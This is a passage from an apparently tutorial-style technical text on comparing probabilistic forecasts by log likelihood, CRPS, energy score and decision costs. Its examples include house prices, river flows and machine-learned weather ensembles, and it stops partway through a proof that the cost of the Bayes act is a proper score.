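Suppose a bookmaker turns model A's probabilities into fair odds, so that a bet on an outcome with probability 0.25 pays four times the stake. A bettor who trusts model B spreads all her money over the possible outcomes in proportion to B's probabilities, a strategy called Kelly betting. If B gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.5, half her money was on it and she now has twice what she started with. Each bet multiplies her wealth by the ratio of the two probabilities, or of the two densities if the outcomes are narrow ranges of a number. After $n$ bets it has grown by a factor of

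$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q_B(y_i)}{q_A(y_i)} = e^{\,n(L_B-L_A)},$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the models' predictive log likelihoods on those outcomes. The gap in log likelihood is therefore her growth rate per bet.

In the earlier comparison of two Gaussian models, A has the right mean but half the right spread, while B has a slightly wrong mean and nearly the right spread. B's log likelihood is 0.70 nats higher, so a bettor using B against A's odds would typically double her money with every bet. Yet A has the lower MSE and the lower expected CRPS (0.610 against 0.632). A bookmaker who chose A by either measure would soon be bankrupt. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes the same point about any score other than log likelihood.

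In data compression, the ideal code uses $-\log_2 P$ bits for a value with probability $P$, so common values get short codes. If house 2's price has a true standard deviation of $30,000, a code based on the true distribution uses 6.95 bits on average to record the price to the nearest $1,000. A code based on a prediction with half that standard deviation uses 8.12 bits. The extra 1.16 bits equal the KL divergence of 0.81 nats, since a bit is 0.693 nats.

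An advantage of one bit in mean predictive log likelihood means that a model gave the outcomes, on geometric average, twice the density that its rival did. This interpretation applies even when the forecast isn't used for betting or data compression. Few users of a forecast compress data or bet their whole wealth, and Du concedes that the betting interpretation assumes a particular scenario, in which one could simply count the money.

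### Why the score has to be a logarithm

A scoring rule is *local* if it depends only on the predicted density at the outcome, as the log score does. Bernardo proved in 1979 that the log score is essentially the only smooth, proper local rule.

The argument is short. Let $s(z)$ be the penalty when the density at the outcome is $z$. If the true density is $p$, a model with density $q$ has an expected penalty of $\int p(y)\,s(q(y))\,dy$, and propriety requires this to be lowest at $q=p$. Starting from $q=p$, move a tiny amount of probability from one value of $y$ to another. At a minimum, such a move cannot change the expected penalty to first order, so $p(y)\,s'(p(y))$ must be the same at both values, and hence at all of them. Any two positive numbers can occur as densities within one distribution, so $z\,s'(z)$ is the same constant for every $z$. Therefore

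$$s(z) = -c\log z + d,$$

with $c$ positive. The constants change only the unit and the zero point. Waghmare and Ziegel derive the result from a general theorem about proper rules.

The word "essentially" covers two exceptions. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) notes that the result needs more than two possible outcomes. With only two, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so the Brier score also depends only on the probability of what happened. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) studies rules that may also use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, which for a single number is

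$$(\log q)''(y) + \tfrac12\big[(\log q)'(y)\big]^2.$$

Multiplying $q$ by a constant does not change this score, so it suits models whose density is known only up to a constant. However, it works poorly when the predicted distribution of a house price has two well-separated peaks, one if planning permission is granted and one if it is refused. Moving probability from one peak to the other hardly changes the slope of $\log q$ within either peak, so the score barely distinguishes a 50% chance of permission from a 10% chance.

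### A default when the uses are unknown

A small KL divergence means that the model gets the probability of every event nearly right. By Pinsker's inequality, the predicted and true probabilities of an event differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With a divergence of 0.001 nats, no probability is off by more than 2.2 percentage points, even for events that nobody had thought of when choosing the model. Unlike an accurate mean, a small divergence also limits how much someone loses on average by acting on the model instead of the truth. If their best and worst possible results differ by $R$, they lose at most $R\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 4.5% of $R$ in this example.

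The guarantee weakens quickly as models get worse. At 2 nats, the limit on the error in a probability is 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. An analyst can estimate only differences in divergence from held-out data, and so can't tell whether the guarantee is useful for the winning model. If every candidate is poor, the one with the smallest divergence may be the worst for a particular purpose. The guarantee also requires limited stakes, so it does not contradict the earlier examples in which a model with a tiny divergence had a hugely wrong mean.

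Deshpande and colleagues mention that some statisticians recommend log likelihood as a "non-informative" loss, meaning one that does not assume a particular use. They reply that non-informative does not mean all-encompassing, and ask analysts to state their goal and choose a measure to match. Du reports a similar division from Bernardo and Smith's textbook on Bayesian theory, which recommends a local scoring rule for pure inference but other rules for practical problems such as stock control. Du adds that someone who can write down the costs of a practical problem should compare models by those costs and needs no scoring rule. On either view, log likelihood is the default when nobody can yet write down the costs.

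### A penalty with no upper limit

The most common objection to the log score is that a single outcome can decide the ranking. Suppose a model predicts a standard normal distribution.

| Outcome | Squared error | NLL (nats) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 36 | 18.9 | 5.44 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 800.9 | 39.4 |

Suppose a model predicts a standard normal distribution in 1,000 cases. If 999 outcomes follow that distribution and the other is 40, the average NLL rises by 0.8, from about 1.42 to 2.22. Halving the predicted spread in all 1,000 cases, without the outlier, would raise it by about as much. The MSE is no more robust, rising from 1 to 2.6, but the CRPS rises only from 0.56 to 0.60. For large errors, squared error and Gaussian NLL grow with the square of the error, while the CRPS grows in proportion to the error.

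If a model assigns zero density to even one observed outcome, its NLL is infinite, however well it predicted the others. Du quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who complained that the log score makes this "an unforgivable sin" and is too sensitive to small differences between small probabilities.

Defenders reply that a forecaster who calls a possible event impossible has made exactly that mistake. Du gives the example of an insurer, who would cover an event for free if they believed it had zero probability. Forecasters can also avoid the penalty with little loss on ordinary data. At an outcome of 40, a Student $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1 has an NLL of only 17.3, which is 784 nats lower than that of a standard normal. On standard normal data its NLL is about 0.04 nats per case higher, so one such outcome offsets the loss on some 18,000 ordinary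 ones. A modeller who expects occasional surprises can therefore allow for them in the predictive distribution, and log likelihood will show whether doing so was worthwhile.

This is a good reply if the outcome of 40 really happened, but a weaker one if somebody mistyped a 4, because the score then depends on which model happened to allow for typing errors. For uncertain measurements, Du suggests combining each predictive distribution with a distribution for the error in the recorded outcome. If one record in a thousand might be wrong and could then be anything from −500 to 500, the penalty at 40 falls from 801 nats to 13.8. In ordinary cases, the adjustment adds about 0.001 nats to the penalty. An analyst should make the same adjustment for every candidate, preferably before seeing the scores.

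Even a genuine extreme outcome is only one observation. The approximate 95% interval for the average NLL in this example is 2.22 ± 1.60, so a ranking that depends on that outcome is weak evidence about future data.

### What the CRPS does differently

The CRPS is the usual alternative for evaluating the whole distribution with less sensitivity to outliers. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) notes that some researchers see this robustness as an advantage, and also that the CRPS rewards predictions close to the outcome. Suppose a house sells for $461,000. One model predicted a uniform distribution from $440,000 to $460,000, and another predicted one from $300,000 to $320,000. Both have an infinite NLL, but the CRPS is about $7,700 for the first and $147,700 for the second.

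Du argues that the CRPS does not reliably give credit for near misses. For a given prediction, the score is best when the outcome falls at the predicted median, even if the model gave that value almost no density. Du illustrates this with two predictions that have the same two-peaked shape but different centres. In the similar example below, which uses the house that needs planning permission, each peak has a standard deviation of $10,000 and the house sells for $700,000.

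| Prediction | Log density at $700,000 | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Equal peaks at $400,000 and $700,000 | −3.9 | $76,200 |
| Equal peaks at $550,000 and $850,000 | −115.7 | $72,200 |

The second prediction has the better CRPS, although it gave almost no probability to a price near $700,000. A single sale can favour the worse prediction, but the CRPS is strictly proper, so the true distribution has the best score on average. If the price really were equally likely to be near $400,000 or near $700,000, the first prediction would have an expected CRPS of $77,800, much better than the second's $147,200. But Du points out that the problem can persist on average when the model is wrong. If every such house sold for about $700,000 and an analyst could only shift a two-peaked prediction up or down, minimising the CRPS would centre the prediction on $700,000, leaving the actual prices in the gap between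 its peaks. Few real models are wrong in this way, so this is a reason to check the density as well as the CRPS rather than to abandon the CRPS.

The two scores also respond differently to a change of scale. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, and Du compares two forecasts of wind speed before and after cubing every value. On the original scale, the CRPS is better for one forecast at speeds below 11.5 and for the other at higher speeds. After cubing, the crossover moves to about 11.9, so between those two speeds the CRPS ranking depends on whether one scores speed or power. The gap in log likelihood is the same on both scales, which is convenient for a general-purpose forecast. A trader who pays for each unit of missing power may do better with a score that depends on the unit, calculated in units of power.

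The two scores also weight noisy cases differently. Fishkov and colleagues give the best expected CRPS for a Gaussian outcome as $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so even perfect predictions have a larger CRPS where there is more noise. Predicting half the true spread lowers the expected log likelihood by 0.81 nats at any noise level, but it raises the expected CRPS by $0.046\sigma$. That increase is $460 for a house whose price has a standard deviation of $10,000 and $4,600 for one with a standard deviation of $100,000. Waghmare and Ziegel cite Bolin and Wallin (2023), who think this gives too much weight to the most variable cases and propose a scaled CRPS.

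Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, cite findings that fitting models by CRPS is often more robust than fitting by log score when the model family is wrong. In one of their simulations, the outcome had two peaks, and the six candidate models were single Gaussians with the same spread and different means. Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their likelihood, put nearly all the weight on one candidate after only ten observations. Wadsworth and Niemi instead chose weights to give the combined distribution a good CRPS. In larger samples, their mixture had a better CRPS and log score than Bayesian model averaging. The improvement probably owes more to combining the models than to the CRPS, since an analyst can also choose mixture weights by log score. The result suggests that when no single candidate fits,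 the best choice by log likelihood may be a combination.

Some researchers report several scores because of these trade-offs. Landsgesell and colleagues do so in ScoringBench because the benchmark is not tied to one application. Du recommends always including log likelihood. Several scores can help diagnose a model, since a good CRPS with a terrible log likelihood suggests that the model considered some of the actual outcomes nearly impossible. But if the scores rank the models differently, somebody still has to decide which one to use. The case for log likelihood is stronger when probabilities are published with no particular use in mind, provided that the extreme outcomes in the test set are real.

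### A good score does not guarantee calibration

A model can have the better log likelihood because it uses more information about each case, even if its probabilities are less reliable. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a standard normal quantity and independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. One model does not use the first quantity and predicts the overall distribution of outcomes. It is perfectly calibrated and has an expected NLL of 1.53. Another model takes the first quantity as an input but predicts a standard deviation of 0.35 instead of 0.5. Its expected NLL is much better, at 0.89, but its 90% intervals contain only 75% of outcomes.

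Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition that separates the two effects. The expected penalty under any proper score is

$$\text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty is the expected score from always predicting the overall distribution. Discrimination is the improvement that the model's information would allow if its predictions were calibrated, and miscalibration is the amount it loses because they are not. For the informed model, uncertainty is 1.53 nats, discrimination is 0.80 and miscalibration is 0.16, so the model gains about five times as much from its information as it loses through overconfidence. Multiplying its predicted spreads by 1.43 would remove the miscalibration and leave the discrimination unchanged.

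*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real data. It compared three pretrained models for tabular data, two versions of TabPFN and one of TabICL, with statistical, tree-based and neural methods on 39 datasets, using between 50 and 20,000 training cases. The pretrained models had the best log likelihood on most datasets, and the two TabPFN versions had the best average ranks at every training size.

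To check calibration, Izbicki and Rodrigues calculated the predicted probability of a value at or below each outcome. If a model is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test statistic is the largest departure from an even spread. With 50 training cases, the TabPFN versions were among the best on this test, with average ranks of 4.4 to 4.6. With 5,000 or more, their ranks worsened to between 7 and 9, and the best calibrated method was usually a mixture density network, a neural network that predicts a weighted sum of Gaussians. Izbicki and Rodrigues suggest recalibrating the pretrained models after training.

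Izbicki and Rodrigues tuned most of the competing methods on a different proper score, which may have slightly favoured the pretrained models on log likelihood. The TabICL results also show that log likelihood can depend on how software produces a density. TabICL predicts quantiles, which Izbicki and Rodrigues turned into a density by interpolating and differentiating numerically. With 20,000 training cases, TabICL had the best average rank on CRPS (1.7), but on log likelihood its average rank was 4.3, behind a neural method and both versions of TabPFN. The researchers think this is probably because the conversion made the densities rough, which affects log likelihood but not CRPS. Targets recorded as round numbers can instead inflate log likelihood.

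Training on a proper score does not guarantee calibration either. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) explain that if the model family is wrong, the model with the best average score may sacrifice some calibration for sharper predictions. They trained three kinds of model on UK wind speeds, and none, not even the most flexible, gave calibrated probabilities for extreme winds. Penalizing miscalibration in the tail improved calibration there but worsened the forecasts of ordinary winds.

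Scores are particularly uninformative about very rare events. Waghmare and Ziegel report a proof that, under weak conditions, two distributions can have nearly the same expected score under a proper rule but quite different tails. In the earlier example, the lump of probability around 10,000 worsened the score by only 0.001 nats but gave outcomes beyond 20 standard deviations a probability of one in a thousand. Someone who needs the probability of a once-in-a-century flood therefore needs evidence about the tail itself.

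### A good score does not guarantee correct parameters

Researchers often fit a model to learn about a parameter, such as the effect of a treatment, rather than to predict. A Bayesian analysis uses a *posterior distribution* to describe what the data imply about the parameter. Exact posteriors often take too long to compute, so researchers use approximations, and many papers compare these by predictive log likelihood. Deshpande and colleagues show that this comparison can select a bad approximation.

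In their main example, they generated 100 observations from a line with a slope of 1 and noise variance $1+\log(1+e^x)$, which grows with the input $x$. They fitted a straight line with the noise variance fixed at 1, which is too small everywhere. They computed the exact posterior under this model, then a series of approximations with increasing uncertainty about the line, and scored each on 10,000 new observations.

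| Posterior | 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.63 to 1.07 |
| Approximation with the highest log likelihood | −0.29 to 1.99 |

The exact interval excludes zero, so a researcher would correctly conclude that the input and the outcome are related. With the approximation that log likelihood selects, the researcher could not rule out a slope of zero.

The wider posterior scores better because it makes up for the missing noise. The noise variance averages about 1.8 over the inputs, but the exact posterior's predictive variance is barely above 1. The best-scoring approximation has a standard deviation of about 0.58 for both the slope and the intercept. This adds $0.34(1+x^2)$ to the predictive variance, which brings its average to about 1.7 and improves the log likelihood by roughly 0.1 nats. As before, the score depends only on the total variance, so it can't be used to detect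 that some of the noise variance has been assigned to the parameters. Estimating the noise variance from the data would have improved the score about as much and kept the slope interval narrow.

The exact posterior is an imperfect standard here because it also relies on the wrong noise variance. An interval that allowed for the real noise would extend about 0.28 on either side of the estimate instead of 0.22. It would still exclude zero, so the approximation leads to the wrong conclusion even when judged against this wider interval.

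The same thing happened with an ordinary approximation method. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 500 observations from a curve using SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the parameter values an optimiser visits late in training. Of the five learning rates they tried, the one with the highest log likelihood gave an interval for the slope of −4.46 to 0.74, while the exact posterior's interval was −1.96 to −1.79.

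The problem can occur even with a correct model when data are scarce. In an experiment with ten observations from a line and the correct noise variance, some approximations that were wider than the exact posterior had a significantly higher log likelihood. A posterior from ten observations is usually centred some way from the true parameters, and a wider one may put more probability near them. The exact posterior's predictions have the highest possible expected log likelihood when averaged over parameter values drawn from the prior. But the result can differ for a single set of parameters, and the true values in this experiment were unusual, since only about 2.5% of draws from the prior would lie further out.

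In all three examples, log likelihood measures how well predictions fit new data, while the quality of an approximation depends on how close it is to the exact posterior. With a correct model and plenty of data, the exact posterior's predictions approach the true distribution, so the two measures should agree. Otherwise, Deshpande and colleagues recommend checking an approximation more directly, for instance against a long run of a slower, more reliable algorithm, or on simple models whose exact posterior is known.

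## Which measure suits a model that will be sampled from?

Sampling from a predictive distribution means drawing random values with the probabilities the model predicts. A reservoir operator might simulate a thousand possible years of river flow and count how often the reservoir runs dry. Planners also use samples as scenarios. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) list public warnings about dangerous weather and renewable energy planning among the decisions that need a range of scenarios.

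Sampling can also carry uncertainty through a later calculation, such as cubing wind speed to work out wind power. If the predicted speed is Gaussian with a mean of 10 metres per second and a standard deviation of 3, the cube of the mean is 1,000, but the mean of the cubes is 1,270. Using only the mean speed would therefore underestimate average power by 21%. Cubing many draws and averaging the results avoids this error.

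All these uses depend on the whole distribution, so MSE is the wrong measure for choosing the model. Log likelihood is much better, but it can miss serious faults when each draw contains many numbers.

### The squared error of a random draw

It may seem natural to judge a simulator by how close its draws come to what happened. Suppose the outcome $Y$ has true mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $X$ is one random draw from a model with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. At a given input the draw and the outcome are independent, so their variances add:

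$$\mathbb{E}\,[(X-Y)^2] = s^2 + \sigma^2 + (m-\mu)^2.$$

A perfect model has $s=\sigma$ and $m=\mu$, so its draws have an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, twice that of the best point prediction, the true mean. Only reducing the spread $s$ can lower this error, and it is lowest when the model has no randomness.

This affects training too. Early weather models that used Monte Carlo dropout to generate random forecasts had too little spread. *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) attributes this to training losses such as MSE that do not reward spread. The formula suggests that training on the squared error of random draws goes further and penalises spread.

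Averaging the draws before comparing them with the outcome removes most of the problem. The mean of $K$ independent draws has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + (m-\mu)^2 + s^2/K$. With 50 draws from a perfect model, that is only 2% above the minimum. Using more draws lowers the measured error without improving the predictive distribution, so an analyst should use the same large number of draws for every model.

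It is also possible to correct for the spread by comparing draws with each other. If $X'$ is another draw from the same model, half the expected value of $(X-X')^2$ is $s^2$. Subtracting this from the squared error of a draw leaves $\sigma^2+(m-\mu)^2$, the usual MSE. Making the same correction with absolute differences gives the CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|.$$

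Unlike MSE, the CRPS is strictly proper. It can also be estimated from draws alone, so it works for simulators that have no formula for their density.

### Two peaks with nothing between them

Suppose a cyclist is equally likely to pass a bollard about a metre to the left or about a metre to the right. The cyclist's position is near −1 or +1 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres around each. The table compares three predictions.

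| Prediction | MSE of the mean | Squared error of one draw | NLL (nats) | CRPS | Draws more than 0.3 from both peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true mixture | 1.01 | 2.02 | −0.19 | 0.53 | 0.3% |
| One Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 1.42 | 0.60 | 71% |
| Always 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | infinite | 1.00 | 100% |

All three predictions have the same mean, so they tie on MSE. The squared error of a single draw is lowest for the prediction that the cyclist will always hit the bollard. The mixture's log likelihood is 1.61 nats higher than the Gaussian's, and the mixture also has the best CRPS. The difference between the mixture and the Gaussian matters for simulating the path, because 51% of the Gaussian's draws fall between the peaks and another 20% fall beyond them.

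If the modeller can use only a single Gaussian, the one in the table has the best log likelihood. A Gaussian centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would produce only realistic positions, but its NLL would be about 99 because it gives almost no probability to passing on the left. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, found the same behaviour when they fitted a Gaussian to data with several peaks. The Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood covered all the data but also gave a lot of probability to places without any, while those fitted by two other criteria covered one peak and missed the rest. They point out that one plausible result can be enough for some kinds of image reconstruction. But a safety simulation can't leave out half of what might happen, so it would be better to fit a mixture.

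### A good log likelihood can come with useless draws

Even a model with an excellent log likelihood may produce mostly noise when each draw contains many numbers. Theis and colleagues explain why with an argument from van den Oord and Dambre. Let $p$ be the joint density of a good model for all the pixels in an image, and let $q$ be the density of random noise. Now build a model that uses $p$ 1% of the time and $q$ 99% of the time. Its density is never below $0.01p$, so

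$$\log\,[\,0.01\,p + 0.99\,q\,] \;\ge\; \log p - \log 100 \;=\; \log p - 4.61.$$

Mixing a good image model with noise, so that 99% of samples are noise, lowers its log likelihood by at most 4.61 nats per image, however many pixels the image has. That would be a huge loss for a model that predicts one number, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so the loss is 0.0015 nats per number. Theis and colleagues note that models of such images can differ by thousands of nats. The mixture could therefore have a higher log likelihood than most competing models, even though it produces mostly noise.

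A tiny loss per number doesn't ensure accurate draws here, because the KL divergence for the whole draw limits the errors in it. That divergence is 4.61 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to rule anything out.

Although the same mixture is very bad at generating images from scratch, it can still work well when the user supplies part of a real image and asks for the rest. If the visible pixels are $e^{20}$ times as probable under $p$ as under $q$, Bayes' rule gives the noise a weight of only about one in five million. Log likelihood rewards this ability to fill in missing pixels, which is of no use to someone who needs complete simulations.

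Nobody would build this mixture on purpose, and a few draws would expose it. But realistic draws don't guarantee a good distribution. Theis and colleagues describe a model that stores its training images and returns one at random with a little noise added. Every draw looks convincing, but the model has a poor log likelihood on new images. A reservoir operator who simulates the future by replaying past years has a similar problem, because no simulated drought will be worse than the worst on record. Both the log likelihood and the draws are therefore worth checking.

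### Outcomes that vary together

A draw often includes several outcomes, such as the flows of two rivers that meet above a town. If the analyst scores each outcome separately and adds the scores, the total does not depend on the predicted correlations, even if each score is strictly proper.

In standardised units, the two flows are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, like the earlier pair of outcomes. The town floods when their sum exceeds 4. One model predicts the true joint distribution. The other predicts the right distribution for each river but treats the rivers as independent.

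| | True distribution | Independent rivers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the separate NLLs | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Average of the separate CRPSs | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Joint NLL | 2.01 | 2.84 |
| Energy score | 0.827 | 0.863 |
| CRPS for the sum of the flows | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Predicted chance of a flood | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The separate scores are identical, but the independent model makes a flood look nearly nine times less likely than it is.

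Joint log likelihood uses the density of both flows together. For a Gaussian prediction of $d$ outcomes with means $m$ and covariance matrix $C$, which includes the correlations, it is

$$-\tfrac12 (y-m)^{\top}C^{-1}(y-m) - \tfrac12\log\det C - \tfrac d2\log 2\pi.$$

*Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* uses this formula, with the means set to zero, to fit its models.

The *energy score* extends the CRPS to several outcomes by replacing absolute differences with distances between vectors:

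$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}\,\|X-y\|^{\beta} - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X-X'\|^{\beta}, \qquad 0<\beta<2.$$

The table uses the usual choice, $\beta=1$. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* trains models with scores of this kind, which are strictly proper. Like the CRPS, the energy score requires only draws from the model. It depends on the units of the outcomes, so the analyst has to scale them sensibly or the outcome with the largest numbers will dominate the score.

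In the river example, treating the flows as independent worsens the energy score by 4%, and predicting the right correlation but half the right spread for both flows worsens it by 8%. Joint log likelihood ranks these mistakes the same way and in similar proportion, with losses of 0.83 and 1.61 nats. The two scores differ more as the correlation approaches 1, because the log likelihood lost by ignoring the correlation grows without limit, while the loss in energy score never exceeds about 7%. Joint log likelihood is therefore the stronger test of whether draws follow a tight relationship, such as a physical law that connects two outcomes.

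### Why forecasts trained on squared error blur

Machine-learned weather forecasting shows these choices in practice. A neural network learns to predict the atmosphere several hours ahead by training on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It then uses each prediction as the input for the next, until the forecast covers 10 or 15 days. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts for the same period, and in a probabilistic model each member is one draw.

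Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of ten grid cells, all equally likely, and each cell has the value 1 if the storm hits it and 0 otherwise. A forecast that puts the storm in a random cell has an expected total squared error of 1.8, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was predicted and where it occurred, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Predicting 0.1 in every cell reduces the error to 0.9. Even predicting no storm does better than picking a random cell, with an error of 1.

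Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much blurring squared error rewards. Let the outcome have a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast have a standard deviation of $a$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the outcome. The expected squared error is

$$a^2 + 1 - 2a\rho,$$

which is lowest at $a=\rho$. If the correlation is only 0.5, the best forecast varies half as much as the real weather. The same reasoning applies separately at each spatial scale. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, so training on squared error smooths them more.

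GraphCast, a widely used network trained on squared error, has grid points less than 30 km apart, but in its five-day forecasts even features with a wavelength of 1,250 km had lost a quarter of their energy. Subich and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast with a loss that scores the strength of the variation at each scale separately from its position. The new forecasts were realistic down to about 160 km. At smaller scales they had too much variation rather than too little.

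Subich and colleagues compared the two versions as ensembles by combining forecasts that started at different times but covered the same moment. The new loss improved the CRPS, while the RMSE of the ensemble mean hardly changed. Both versions predicted the positions of tropical cyclones equally well, but the original made the storms too weak. RMSE and storm positions alone would have given little reason to prefer the new version.

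The smoother of two models can have the lower RMSE. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) compares training on squared error with training on a loss based on wavelets, which separate a weather map into features of different sizes. The model trained on squared error generally had a slightly lower RMSE at individual locations. The wavelet-trained model generally had a better CRPS over neighbourhoods of grid points and preserved more medium-sized variation in temperature and humidity.

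### A simulator can also predict the mean better

The mean of an ensemble trained to produce realistic weather can be more accurate than the forecast of a network trained on squared error. According to *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), ArchesWeather minimises squared error one step ahead, then feeds its predictions back in to forecast further. *ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a generative model that uses flow matching, a variant of diffusion, to turn those predictions into realistic weather states.

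*(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) reports that in ten-day forecasts of temperature near the ground, ArchesWeather had an RMSE of 2.32 degrees and the mean of the ArchesWeatherGen ensemble had an RMSE of 2.05 degrees, about 12% lower. The wind power example suggests why. Future weather depends nonlinearly on the current state, so running an average state forward does not give the average of the possible futures. Running each possible state forward and averaging at the end avoids that error.

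Diaconu, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on fluid simulations in *Probabilistic Retrofitting of Learned Simulators*. They took networks trained on squared or absolute error and continued training them in two ways, with equal computing budgets. One version kept a loss for single predictions, and the other received random noise as an extra input and trained on the CRPS. Over long simulations of individual systems, the random version's CRPS was 20% to 54% lower, and the RMSE of its 16-member mean was up to 30% lower. In a simulation of convection, the single predictions had blurred badly by step 65, while the random version's predictions kept their fine detail.

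Much of the improvement in CRPS would be expected even if the predicted mean were no better. If the outcome is Gaussian and the predicted mean is exactly right, replacing the single prediction with the true distribution lowers the expected CRPS by 29%. The improvement in RMSE is more informative, but Diaconu and colleagues found no clear gain for one of their three network families, and the RMSE got worse in a test where the flow was not chaotic.

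### Ensembles trained on the CRPS or by diffusion

Most systems of this kind produce draws without a usable density, and estimating a density from draws introduces errors. Forecasters therefore usually compare the systems by CRPS. Rühling Cachay and colleagues report the following scores for geopotential, a measure of the height of a pressure level, at the level with about half of the atmosphere's mass below it. Their model, U-Cast, combines four networks.

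| Ensemble | Method | CRPS, day 1 | CRPS, day 3 | CRPS, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Cast | Trained on the CRPS | 19.6 | 53.5 | 253 |
| GenCast | Diffusion | 20.2 | 54.3 | 254 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Flow matching | 21.2 | 55.8 | 254 |
| NeuralGCM | Physics combined with a network | 22.9 | 54.6 | 254 |
| ECMWF ensemble | Physics | 22.4 | 58.3 | 262 |

By day 10 the four machine-learned systems have almost the same average CRPS, but their individual forecasts may still differ in quality. U-Cast's maps contain systematic artefacts near the poles, probably because the network treats the globe as a flat grid, and these artefacts are barely visible in the average CRPS.

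Whether to train with diffusion or on the CRPS is less clear. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), FGN, a system trained on the CRPS at each location, beat GenCast by an average of 6.5% on CRPS and 5.8% on the RMSE of the ensemble mean. FGN is much larger than GenCast, but a smaller version with a single network still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

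In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) trained three models in one framework, each with a different method. The model trained with stochastic interpolants, a method related to diffusion, beat GenCast on both CRPS and RMSE for about the first week. The ordinary diffusion model roughly matched GenCast but was worse on geopotential. The CRPS-trained model was worse for the first two days but better around days 8 to 10. It also had more parameters and twice as many training cycles, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

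### Do the members look like real weather?

Training on the CRPS at each location does not guarantee realistic maps, because scoring locations separately does not measure the correlation between them, as in the rivers example. Kossaifi and colleagues report that maps from such models tend to have too little fine detail, and they added a term to the loss that scores the variation at each spatial scale.

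Alet and colleagues obtained good spatial structure without such a term. They think this is because all the randomness in FGN's roughly 87 million output values comes from 32 random numbers, which affect every location. The network can't easily vary one place independently of its neighbours, so the simplest way to predict each place well may be to learn how places vary together. However, some humidity maps show faint honeycomb artefacts that match the network's internal grid.

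Forecasters often check detail with a *power spectrum*, which shows how much a map varies at each spatial scale. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, reports spectra as well as CRPS and RMSE for an ensemble trained on the CRPS. Its average CRPS was 8.3% lower than the ECMWF ensemble's. On day 1, the RMSE of its mean was 7% lower for geopotential and 23% lower for temperature about 1.5 km up. For three variables, the spectra of individual members stayed within 2.5% of ERA5 for ten days, although Cheon found 31% too much power elsewhere. The spectrum is only a partial check, because a map can have the right amount of variation at every scale and still put storms in impossible places.

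Looking at maps can reveal other faults, but it is hard to do systematically. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports no visible blurring in a 60-day forecast from a CRPS-trained model, but this is based on a single ensemble member.

A more useful test is to calculate a quantity from each draw and score its distribution. Alet and colleagues averaged the weather over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, where wrong correlations between locations would give the averages the wrong spread. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's for these regional averages and 4.8% better for wind speed, which depends on two wind components together. A reservoir operator can likewise calculate the lowest water level in each simulated year and score those levels against the lowest level that occurred. If a planning program will use the draws to choose actions, the operator can also compare models by the results of those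 actions.

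## What if the prediction feeds a decision with its own costs?

When a prediction determines how much stock to order or where to send supplies, an analyst who knows the cost of each possible mistake can compare models by the cost of the decisions they lead to. For each held-out case, the analyst finds the action with the lowest expected cost under the model's predictive distribution, then calculates what that action would have cost given the actual outcome. The average of these costs is a proper scoring rule.

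### Why the cost of the best action is a proper score

Let $L(a,y)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. Let $a_q$ be the action with the lowest expected loss under the predictive distribution $q$, which statisticians call the *Bayes act*. The score is the loss that this action leads to, $S(q,y)=L(a_q,y)$. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give a one-line proof that it is proper. If the outcome follows $p$, then

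$$\mathbb{E}_p[S(q,Y)] = \mathbb{E}_p[L(a_q,Y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_p[L(a_p,Y)] = \mathbb{E}_p[S(p,Y)],$$

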